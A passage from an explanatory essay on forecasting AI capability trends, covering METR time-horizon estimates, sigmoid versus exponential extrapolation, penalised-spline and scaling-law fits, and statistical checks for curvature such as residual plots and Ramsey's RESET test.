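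Cotra's forecast shows how quickly the log-linear trend fell behind. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, extending the 2019–2025 doubling rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, half her median, though she cautioned against taking that figure literally because the benchmark was nearly saturated.

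That saturation soon stopped METR from testing the curves with the same tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) had forecast a 16-hour horizon for Mythos, using a regression of horizon on general capability scores for 14 reasoning-era models (R² = 0.977). METR's tasks could not show whether that forecast or a much higher one was correct.

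The base-and-reasoning sigmoid is harder to judge than the simple one. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flatten afterwards, so no measurement made by May could distinguish this sigmoid from the exponential. Later evidence comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, although only a few months had passed since the forecasts diverged.

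The update also found that models performed worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons may therefore grow exponentially on automatically checkable tasks but be much shorter, and perhaps follow a different trend, on other tasks.

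*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism using data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Gaps of this size are not surprising, since METR (2026) had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, so Naam's more important claim is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. Four months is too short to establish a different curve, but the slower growth is a reason not to apply METR's slope to ordinary research work.

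### How much the success curve moves a horizon

The other straight line relates the log-odds of success to log task length, and it affects each point on the chart. METR (2026) examined its effect in a March note that focuses on Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the end of the task suite.

Strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, which the logistic curve predicts should almost never happen. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. For a model whose horizon is near the top of the suite's range, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

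METR then tried other success curves, including ones with thicker tails and several that assume no formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Other choices mattered as much:

- Using only private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public research tasks.
- Allowing for noise in the human completion times might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, with anything from no reduction to 60% plausible.
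- Correcting an earlier mistake, a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

None of these adjustments alone brings Opus 4.6 below the simple sigmoid's ceiling, but they show that its horizon is too uncertain to distinguish between moderately different growth curves. According to METR, the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of the modelling choices, often a factor of two in either direction. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the 66-hour interval is an extrapolation.

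The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through both stages of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On a log scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks.

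### A shared spline for task difficulty

In its March note, METR also fitted a separate monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend but cannot switch between rising and falling, to each AI system. The splines did not predict held-out tasks better than a logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems. Even estimating a separate slope for each system added noise that outweighed the benefit.

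In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a better use for a spline. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let all the systems share one curve:

log-odds of success = αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t)

The number αⱼ is the ability of system j, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. If f is a straight line, the model is METR's logistic model with a common slope, which Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline. Their spline for f has four interior knots and can only rise. They estimated it from all the systems' data together, so it needs far fewer parameters than 26 separate curves.

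The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. This makes moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

A second version of the model also allows individual tasks and families of similar tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests, and repeated attempts at a task to have correlated results. Under the baseline, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results.

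Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on held-out task families, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. The point estimates beat the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, whose success curves pass through the flat region. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the fitted curves were nearly the same. The spline therefore corrects a real omitted nonlinear term, but it changes the fit much more for systems in the middle of the historical record than for those at the frontier.

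Nguyen and Fithian point out that this result does not challenge the exponential trend over time, because their model does not use release dates. They also found that the rescaled abilities αⱼ match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line conversion seems to have produced a good measure of ability, even where it gives the wrong human time.

The shape of f could still bend the trend in future. If ability rises steadily, the growth rate of log-horizon is

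(growth rate of ability) / (β × slope of f)

where the slope is the one at the system's current horizon. Suppose f became twice as steep for tasks longer than 30 hours. The horizon's doubling time would then double, with no slowdown in ability. A flat stretch would produce a sudden acceleration instead. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same straight line, so a forecaster who saw future horizons level off would need to check whether AI progress had slowed or the tasks had become harder for their length.

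### The argument over assuming a sigmoid

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander agrees with critics of AI forecasts that exponential growth must eventually level off, but he rejects their frequent inference that a plateau is coming soon. He lists earlier predictions that failed because growth or decline continued for longer than expected. Forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installation was about to stop accelerating, and United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues' sigmoid at the top of this list, because the next model released after their analysis was far above the curve.

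For a forecaster who knows nothing about the process behind a trend, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default: a trend should last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next s years is

s / (a + s)

If the era of scaling began in 2019, the trend is seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. He argues that anyone who predicts an earlier plateau should explain the mechanism and address existing models of data-centre growth and algorithmic progress.

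The best reply to Alexander uses Ge and colleagues' distinction between base models and reasoning. If overall progress depends on a succession of technologies, the age of the trend depends on which technology the forecaster counts from. Reasoning models had existed for about a year and a half in early 2026, and the same formula gives a trend of that age a 57% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law doesn't determine which starting date to use. Alexander's examples are also all cases where forecasters predicted levelling off too early, and his own chart of airspeed records shows a trend that did stop.

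Ge and colleagues also called continued exponential growth plausible. They presented the sigmoid as an alternative that the data could not exclude, not as a forecast. The later horizons rule out the ceiling in their simple curve, but they do not show that reasoning will keep improving at the same rate.

Alexander is right that a fitted inflection point was a poor reason to expect a plateau in 2026. But even with the 2019 starting date, his default rule gives a 30% chance that the trend ends within three years, which is roughly when the original line reaches a one-month horizon, one of METR's more distant milestones. Forecasts should give more weight to what is known about the inputs, such as a projected slowdown in compute growth, than to either the default rule or the sigmoid.

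## Does a curve that fits better also forecast better outside the data?

A curve that fits better usually forecasts better just beyond the data, because its slope at the edge is more accurate. Further out, the forecast depends mostly on how the analyst assumes the curve will continue, because curves that fit the data equally well can diverge widely.

### How a penalised spline continues past the last data point

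There are no observations beyond the largest model, so only the penalty determines the spline's coefficients there. These coefficients take values that add nothing to the penalty. The shape of the forecast therefore depends on which differences between neighbouring coefficients the analyst penalises.

| Differences penalised | Next coefficient | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| First | δⱼ = δⱼ₋₁ | Flat |
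| Second | δⱼ = 2δⱼ₋₁ − δⱼ₋₂ | Straight line |
| Third | δⱼ = 3δⱼ₋₁ − 3δⱼ₋₂ + δⱼ₋₃ | Parabola |

The smoothing parameter λ affects where the continuation starts and how steep it is, but not which of these shapes it takes.

Currie, Durban and Eilers, in *Smoothing and forecasting mortality rates*, fitted splines to the 1947–1999 death rates of 65-year-old men with UK life insurance and extended the curves to 2050. Changing the order of the penalty made no visible difference to the coefficients up to 1999, but the forecasts after 1999 diverged widely.

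Currie and colleagues preferred a second-difference penalty, which on their logarithmic scale makes forecast mortality keep improving at a constant rate. When they fitted the model only to data up to 1974, its forecasts for 1975 to 1999 were generally too high for ages over 50, because mortality fell faster than before, but the actual death rates stayed within the 95% intervals. A third-difference penalty would have matched the later rates at age 65 very well, yet they rejected it for fifty-year forecasts because the results looked implausible.

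Second differences also did best in the retrospective test in *Probabilistic Mortality Forecasting with Varying Age-Specific Survival Improvements* (2013). Camarda (2020), in *Smooth Constrained Mortality Forecasting*, describes these splines as flexible when fitting but blindly adherent when extrapolating.

### The logistic example with a perfect fit

The earlier logistic curve passes through 0.50 at x = 24 and has a ceiling of 1. With enough precise data up to x = 24, a spline would match the curve exactly over that range. The curve's slope at x = 24 is 1.5/4 = 0.375, and a second-difference penalty extends the spline from there as a straight line with the same slope. The table compares this forecast with the plain line fitted to the models at x = 21 to 24, which has a slope of 0.160.

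| x | Plain line | Exact curve, continued straight | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.875 | 0.82 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 27 | 0.91 | 1.625 | 0.99 |

At 10 times the largest compute in the data, the spline's forecast is off by 6 points and the line's by 23. At 100 times, the spline's is off by 30 points and the line's by 21. The line does better there by luck, because its slope is too low for the end of the data but closer to the average slope beyond it, where the curve flattens.

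A third-difference penalty would give the same forecast here, because the logistic curve has no curvature at its midpoint. The penalties would give different forecasts if the data stopped one step earlier, at x = 23.

| x | Flat | Straight line | Parabola | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 26 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 1.81 | 0.95 |

All three curves fit the data perfectly, so no measure of fit could help the forecaster choose among them. The parabola's forecast is almost exactly right one step ahead but the worst of the three at three steps ahead.

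Real measurements also contain noise, and a flexible curve magnifies it. With four evenly spaced models, the forecast from a spline that passes through every point and then continues in a straight line depends only on the last two scores. The next table shows the typical random error in a forecast as a multiple of the random error in each score.

| Forecast from four models | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
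|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to all four | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Line through the last two | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Parabola through the last three | 4.4 | 10.4 |

If each score has a random error of 3 points, the two-step forecasts have random errors of about 5, 11 and 31 points. This may help explain why higher-order penalties can extrapolate erratically, as *On semiparametric regression with O'Sullivan penalised splines* (2007) warns. With a second-difference penalty, raising λ reduces this noise but brings back the plain line's bias.

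### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A forecaster who expects capability to level off could fit a sigmoid instead. Its forecasts eventually flatten, but data from the lower part of the curve contain very little information about where they will flatten.

Write u = exp(k·(x − c)) for the exponential that a logistic curve follows when scores are low, and A for the ceiling. The score is then

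y = u / (1 + u/A) = u·(1 − y/A)

The ceiling's only effect is to pull the score below the exponential by a proportion y/A, so a score at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential. The next table gives the scores for three ceilings, all with k = 1.5 and c = 24.

| x | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 75% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 22 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 23 | 15.4% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
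| 24 | 33.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| 26 | 48.8% | 72.3% | 95.3% |

Up to x = 22, the three curves stay within about 0.2 points of each other. On a benchmark with 500 questions, sampling error alone is about one point at that level.

The problem is worse in practice because the forecaster also has to estimate k and c. With k raised to 1.62 and a slight shift, a sigmoid with a 50% ceiling comes within about 0.3 points of all three scores in the last column from x = 21 to 23. At x = 26, it predicts 49%, but the true score is 95%.

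Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, calls it hopeless to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from its left tail, even when the curve is known to be logistic. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the simulated data come from the early and middle phases of growth, although the ceiling is still technically identifiable, meaning that perfect data would determine it. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* uses about 35,000 fits to simulated data, and its rule of thumb for the size of the errors applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve.

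Even when the steepest point of a curve is clearly visible in the data, the estimated ceiling depends on the formula. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, whereas a Gompertz curve, the lopsided sigmoid derived earlier from errors on individual tokens, is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling. If scores rise fastest at 30%, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 60% and a Gompertz curve implies 82%.

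*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives a reason to distrust any formula whose ceiling can be calculated from early data. The first people to adopt a new product may differ from everyone else, and if they do, we can't use their behaviour to predict when adoption will slow or how far it will spread. The formula still produces a number, but it doesn't supply the missing information. The same could happen with a benchmark if its easy and hard questions require different abilities.

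### A slowdown that need not end in a plateau

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, worked through this problem with Spain's first wave of COVID-19. Their model includes people who enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. While infections are still a small share of the population, they initially grow at a rate of β − ρ a day, where β is the rate of transmission and ρ the rate at which people recover or die. As confinement takes effect, the growth rate falls towards

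β·p/(p + q) − ρ

If this number is negative, infections peak and decline. If it is positive, infections keep growing exponentially at a slower rate until there start to be too few people left to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend does not show which case the country is in.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to daily data up to 29 March 2020. It matched past cases well and gave only a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened its restrictions on 30 March, which no curve fitted to earlier data could have predicted, so the peak doesn't prove the model wrong. After the peak, the fits looked more precise, but cases still departed from the most likely forecast within about two weeks.

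They then repeated the exercise with noise-free data generated by the model itself. With β = 0.425, ρ = 0.021, p = 0.007 and q = 0.062, daily growth falls from 0.40 to 0.022, so the doubling time lengthens from less than two days to about a month. Infections never peak under confinement with these settings, although they would have with p = 0.003. Fitting the model to the growth phase alone correctly produced only a 3% chance that the epidemic would be controlled, but the range of possible trajectories was still very wide. Better measurement alone would therefore not have made a precise forecast possible.

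Castro and colleagues point out that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent growth that slows without eventually stopping. If compute grows more slowly, AI time horizons could keep growing exponentially at a lower rate, with no apparent ceiling. A forecaster who fitted a sigmoid to that slowdown would still predict a plateau.

### Scaling laws that fit almost equally well

The standard formula for pretraining loss, a floor plus power-law terms, has the same weakness. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for sets of parameters that fit a series of training runs almost equally well but give different forecasts. On synthetic data, they found two fits with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the training range, the two fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6.

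They established the 1% figure with a search that rules out whole regions of parameter values. They first rewrote the formula so that increasing any parameter increases every predicted loss. The lowest and highest corners of a block of parameter values then give the smallest and largest predictions within it, and these give a lower bound on the error of any fit in the block. The search discards blocks that cannot beat the best fit found so far, splits the remaining blocks and repeats. Ordinary fitting software instead tries many starting points and returns the best result it finds, which may not be the best possible fit.

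Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published sets of runs, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3. They fitted each set with the usual method from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other parameters that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the alternatives' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this range comes from poor optimisation, since the errors of the usual fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

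These factors correspond to much smaller changes in loss. In the formula fitted earlier to the Chinchilla data, increasing compute 75-fold from 10²⁴ FLOP reduces the loss from 1.96 to 1.89, a drop of less than 4%. Two forecasts can therefore give nearly the same loss for a planned model but very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss. The range of near-optimal fits is not a confidence interval, because it assigns no probability to the fits it contains.

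### Contests on held-out larger runs

Three teams tested new formulas in 2026 by fitting them to some training runs and forecasting others outside the fitted range. The new formulas usually forecast those runs more accurately than the formulas they were compared with.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, started from a systematic error in the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate contributions from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. The formula is accurate for balanced runs but misses in opposite directions for small models trained on a lot of data and large models trained on little. Their replacement adds one parameter, k:

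L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. For any other k, the benefit of more data depends on model size. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main sets of runs.

Their main comparison used Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs with between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. They divided the runs into 14 groups by the ratio of tokens to parameters, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and fitted every formula to the rest. The average error on the 112 held-out runs was 0.60% for the new formula, 0.80% for a nine-parameter formula designed for the Farseer data, and 2.34% for Chinchilla's formula.

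The new formula's advantage almost disappeared on seven larger Farseer runs, where its error was 2.31% and Chinchilla's was 2.46%. These runs had up to 25 billion parameters and up to 453 billion tokens, so each used at most about 17 times the compute of the largest run in the main collection. But on three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest model in Videau and colleagues' own collection, the new formula's error was 0.70%, compared with 5.17% for Chinchilla's.

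Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, changed the other end of the curve. The Chinchilla formula predicts an unlimited loss as models or datasets shrink, although a model that has learned nothing can simply spread its guesses evenly. They therefore used

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h / (1 + h)

where h combines the effects of too few parameters, too little training and overfitting, and L₀ is the loss from even guessing. They calculated L₀ instead of fitting it. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, it is ln(32,000), or about 10.4.

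They ran 18 tests on nine datasets, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data, usually about a tenth of the total. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 tests, and in those it beat the best competitor by a median factor of 1.5. The two exceptions were a test on language models trained on children's stories and one on recognising handwritten digits. A broken power law with two bends, which can take many more shapes, never had the lowest error, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it had to combine all the inputs into a single number.

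*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs at once. Its formula gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three simpler versions gave the best extrapolation less often, though they can approximate the same relationships just as closely when given enough bends, so flexibility cannot explain the difference. The full formula adds structure, such as limits on performance when one input is scarce and terms for overfitting.

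The table gives errors in predicted loss. The first three rows are average percentage errors. The last two are root-mean-square errors in log loss, which are close to percentage errors when they are small.

| Test | Chinchilla formula | New formula | Held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 2.34% | 0.60% | Top eight by compute in each of 14 groups |
| Videau and colleagues, larger Farseer runs | 2.46% | 2.31% | At most about 17 times the largest run in the collection |
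| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 5.17% | 0.70% | About 10 times the largest run in the collection |
| Bryant and Liu, Chinchilla data | 2.3% | 0.8% | Top tenth by compute |
| Caballero and colleagues, Chinchilla data | 1.7% | 0.4% | Runs beyond the fitted range |

A close fit inside the range still did not reliably predict accuracy outside it. The Chinchilla formula had an R² of at least 0.992 on both of Videau and colleagues' full collections. On their own runs, the nine-parameter formula had about twice the error of Chinchilla's within the range (1.66% versus 0.81%) but a somewhat smaller error on the three largest runs (3.98% versus 5.17%).

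The same reversal occurred with a single formula. When the new formula was fitted only to low-compute Farseer runs, with either small models or little data, its error inside the range roughly doubled, from 0.41% to 0.85%, but its error on the seven largest runs fell from 2.31% to 1.51%. With so few large runs, these reversals could partly be due to chance.

The rankings also depend on how each team ran its comparison. Both Videau and colleagues and Bryant and Liu tested the nine-parameter formula on Farseer runs with more data than those used for fitting. Videau and colleagues found that it had about twice the error of Chinchilla's formula, while Bryant and Liu found that it had about half. The teams held out different runs, used different fitting software, and were each testing a formula of their own. Videau and colleagues also suspected that the nine-parameter formula was harder to fit.

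A successful forecast of nearby runs still leaves the floor uncertain. Fitting the full Farseer data gave a floor of 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with the new formula. Videau and colleagues do not believe the floor is really close to zero. A lower k and a higher floor both flatten the curve, and none of their runs is large enough to separate the two effects.

Caballero and colleagues found a similar limit for sudden changes. They trained small networks on a puzzle in which four of 40 inputs determine the answer and loss does not fall for the first few hundred training steps. Their formula forecast the later drop, and in a related test it extrapolated accurately to ten times the scale in several of the formula's inputs at once. But in noise-free simulations of the formula, they could forecast past a bend only if the fitted points came close enough to it.

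### Why forecasts across laboratories are harder

In these comparisons, researchers usually kept the architecture, training data and method fixed and measured loss on the same kind of text. Bryant and Liu warn that their fitted constants apply only to one such recipe and that users should refit them for any other. A chart of frontier AI models mixes recipes from many companies, and developers change their recipes every year.

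The extrapolation distances are also shorter than those in many AI forecasts. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and a three-year forecast requires extrapolating by a factor of about 70.

Small errors in loss can become large errors in capability. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the forecast is 0.6% too high, the error is 0.012 per token. Under the earlier idealised formula, in which a model must get every token right, that error makes the predicted accuracy on a 100-token answer too low by a factor of 3.3. The contests are good evidence that a better formula can improve forecasts of loss about one tenfold step beyond the data, within a single recipe. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between curves that forecast time horizons or benchmark scores several years ahead.

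### What has to come from outside the data

Known limits are the easiest outside information to add. A forecaster can fit the spline to the log-odds of a benchmark score, so that even a straight-line extrapolation keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. This removes the error entirely in the earlier logistic example.

Extrapolating the log-odds instead of the raw score helps less if the true ceiling is lower than the assumed one. Suppose the ceiling is 75% and the forecaster knows the curve exactly up to x = 24. At x = 26, extending the raw score in a straight line predicts 98% and extending the log-odds predicts 88%, but the true score is 72%. Checking the benchmark's answer key for mistakes could reveal a lower ceiling, which fitting a curve to early scores would not.

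Theory can narrow the choice of curve shapes if it has support beyond the fit. For example, Bryant and Liu could calculate the loss from uniform guessing without training a model. Currie and colleagues similarly used the well-established fact that pensioners with larger pensions tend to die at lower rates. Death rates weighted by pension size are therefore lower than rates that count every person equally. When they forecast the two rates separately, the forecasts crossed, so they refitted the model with the two curves kept parallel at each age.

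Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can help forecasters predict when it will change. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquito numbers there drop sharply from May each year, so the researchers could infer that the turning point would probably come before then. For AI, information such as planned data centres, chip supply and developers' budgets can help forecasters date a slowdown in compute, but they still need to estimate how capability responds to compute beyond the largest existing model.

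## How can a forecaster check for missing curvature with few data points?

With 12 to 40 models, a forecaster can detect severe curvature but will usually miss slight curvature, even when it would spoil a forecast at 100 times more compute. The checks are still worth running, starting with the simplest, because they take little effort and sometimes reveal a serious problem.

The earlier quadratic example shows how sensitive each check is. It has q = −0.5, models evenly spaced over four tenfold steps of compute, and 3 points of random scatter. If scores rise by 8 points per tenfold step on average, the gain falls from 10 points per step at the smallest model to 6 at the largest. A straight line then predicts scores about 7 points too high two tenfold steps beyond the largest model.

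### Residuals

The simplest check is to plot the residuals (actual scores minus the line's) against log-compute. A levelling-off shape leaves the negative, positive, negative pattern described earlier, and a threshold shape leaves a positive, negative, positive one. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for such trends before using a fit to allocate a larger budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a change in the training data mix or an optimiser problem can also leave systematic residuals.

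In small samples, these patterns often arise by chance. If the true relation is exactly straight and four models are evenly spaced, the two outer residuals have one sign and the two inner residuals have the opposite sign about 41% of the time. With 12 models, a clear pattern is less likely to be chance, but the example's curvature adds only about 1 point to the residuals at either end, which would be hard to see against the 3 points of scatter.

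Curvature is much easier to see with thousands of training runs. For language models trained on simulated faulty hardware, *Fault-tolerant foundation models* adds a squared term in the logarithm of model size to the standard scaling law. The researchers could also see the trend in processed data without fitting the formula. But their largest models had about a billion parameters, and they could not determine how the curve continues beyond that.

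The forecaster should also refit the line without the smallest model and then without the largest. Lourie and colleagues show that errors at the ends of the range distort an extrapolation most. In the example with 12 models, a 3-point error in the largest model's score shifts the line's forecast for two steps ahead by 1.5 points and a quadratic's by 6 points.

### Early and late windows

A forecaster can also fit separate lines to the smaller and larger halves of the models, or to the earlier and later halves of a trend over time, and compare their slopes. In the example with 12 models, the true slope differs by 2.2 points per tenfold step between the halves, but the standard error of the estimated difference is 2.8, so about one time in five the slope would appear to rise even though the curve is levelling off.

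Bigger changes are easier to find. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon data, describes a well-known kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using mostly later models, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, compared with METR's estimate of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for the whole period. The kink shows that the trend changed, but a switch to a different kind of model could explain it as easily as a smooth curve could.

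Ho and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting a change in trend. They simulated benchmark scores in which capability growth switched to a faster trend, then compared the slopes before and after a cutoff. They report that their method reliably detects the acceleration within two to three months under realistic conditions, and they tested it on simulated data with no acceleration as well. An abrupt change measured on many benchmarks is easier to detect than a gradual curve in a dozen scores. Forecasters should choose the cutoff in advance, because trying many cutoffs and keeping the most striking result raises the risk of a false alarm.

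### Adding a squared term

A more formal check is to add q·x² to the regression and test whether q differs from zero. The next table gives the smallest curvature that this test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, with 3 points of scatter and the same range of compute. It also shows how far a straight line would miss if the true curve were a parabola with that much curvature.

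| Models | Smallest detectable q (either sign) | Gain per tenfold step, smallest to largest model | Line's miss one step ahead | Line's miss two steps ahead | Chance of detecting q = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 16 to 0 | 15 points | 28 points | 11% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 14 to 2 | 11 points | 22 points | 15% |
| 40 | 1.1 | 12 to 4 | 8 points | 16 points | 25% |
| 120 | 0.6 | 11 to 5 | 5 points | 9 points | 59% |

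With 12 models, the test reliably detects curvature only if the curve is completely flat by the largest model. Beyond that model, the parabola would turn downwards and exaggerate the line's error, but even if scores stayed flat, the line would be 13 points too high one step ahead and 21 points too high two steps ahead. Detecting the example's gentler curve 80% of the time would take about 200 models.

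The smallest detectable curvature is about three times the standard error of q. The standard error is proportional to the scatter and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models and to the square of the range. Doubling the range from four orders of magnitude to eight makes the test four times as sensitive, and may be easier than finding the 16 times as many models needed for the same gain. The extra range helps only if the same curve applies throughout it.

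The same calculation applies to Kwa and colleagues' 12 frontier models. An R² of 0.96 implies scatter of about 0.7 doublings around their trend. With the models evenly spaced over six years, the test would reliably detect acceleration only if the doubling time had fallen from about 670 days at the start to about 120 at the end. One year after the last model, a trend that curved this much would be almost six times the straight line's forecast.

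When the test detects a gentle bend, the estimate exaggerates its size. With 12 models, an estimate of q must be at least about 1.4 in absolute value to be significant, which is almost three times the true value in the example. A forecaster who switched to the quadratic only after a significant result would therefore overcorrect.

With few data points, information criteria require less evidence to add a term than a significance test at the usual 5% level. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a review by the STRATOS initiative, which develops guidance on statistical methods for observational studies, notes that using AIC to decide on one extra parameter is equivalent to a significance test at p = 0.157. That figure holds for large samples. With 12 models and a truly straight relation, AIC would add an unnecessary squared term about 23% of the time, and BIC about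 18%.

### Ramsey's RESET test

RESET, a test James Ramsey introduced in 1969, can be used to check for curvature without specifying which predictor has a curved effect. The analyst fits the linear model, adds powers of its fitted values (ŷ², ŷ³ and so on) to the regression, and uses an F-test to check whether they jointly improve the fit.

If log-compute is the only predictor, ŷ² contains the same information as x², so a RESET test with only the squared term is identical to the test of q. The usual version adds ŷ², ŷ³ and ŷ⁴, so it can detect other shapes, but with 12 models it needs roughly 40% more curvature to detect a parabola.

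Long and Trivedi (1992), in *Some Specification Tests for the Linear Regression Model*, tested RESET on 1,000 samples at each of six sizes from 25 to 1,000 observations. With slight nonlinearity and an R² of 0.4, RESET rejected the linear model about as often as it did when the model was correct. With stronger nonlinearity, it rejected the linear model steadily more often as sample size grew, and more often at an R² of 0.8 than at 0.4.

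RESET can also reject a model whose form is correct. When the scatter varied strongly with one predictor, Long and Trivedi found that the standard test rejected correct models more often as the sample grew. A robust version, based on a Lagrange multiplier test, avoided this problem with about 50 or more observations. Benchmark scores have this kind of uneven scatter. On 500 questions, the sampling error is about 2.2 points at a score of 50% but 1 point at 5%. Long and Trivedi recommend running both versions. If only the standard one rejects the model, uneven scatter is the more likely explanation.

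Neither version of the test can distinguish curvature from a missing variable. Both were very good at detecting an omitted predictor with 250 observations, so a rejection might mean that the forecaster left out release date or training method.

### When a curve repays its extra parameters

A spline can follow shapes that a parabola cannot, but it has to improve the fit by more to justify its extra parameters. David Rossell and Francisco Rubio derive the trade-off in *Additive Bayesian variable selection under censoring and misspecification*. For fully observed outcomes and leaving out constants that depend on the prior, their result implies that the method will prefer a nonlinear term with r parameters if

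n·ln(V_line / V_curve) > r·ln(n)

where V_line and V_curve are the residual variances without and with the nonlinear term. This is the same as the BIC rule used earlier, with r parameters instead of one.

| Nonlinear term | Required cut in residual variance, 12 models | Required cut, 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Squared term (r = 1) | 19% | 9% |
| Spline with five parameters (r = 5) | 64% | 37% |

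The curvature in the example accounts for only 4–5% of the residual variance, so neither term would be worth adding. The formula is only a rough guide for 12 models because it is a large-sample result.

Splitting each effect into a straight line and a deviation from it helps because the line can capture much of a curved effect with one parameter. In simulations with 100 and 500 observations, Rossell and Rubio found that a spline basis with five parameters worked better than one with 10 or 15 for a strongly curved effect, and about as well for a nearly straight one.

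The split makes it easier to detect that compute has an effect, but no easier to detect that the effect is curved. If the method selects only the linear part, the data don't justify the extra parameters, but the relation may still be curved.

### Repeating predictor selection

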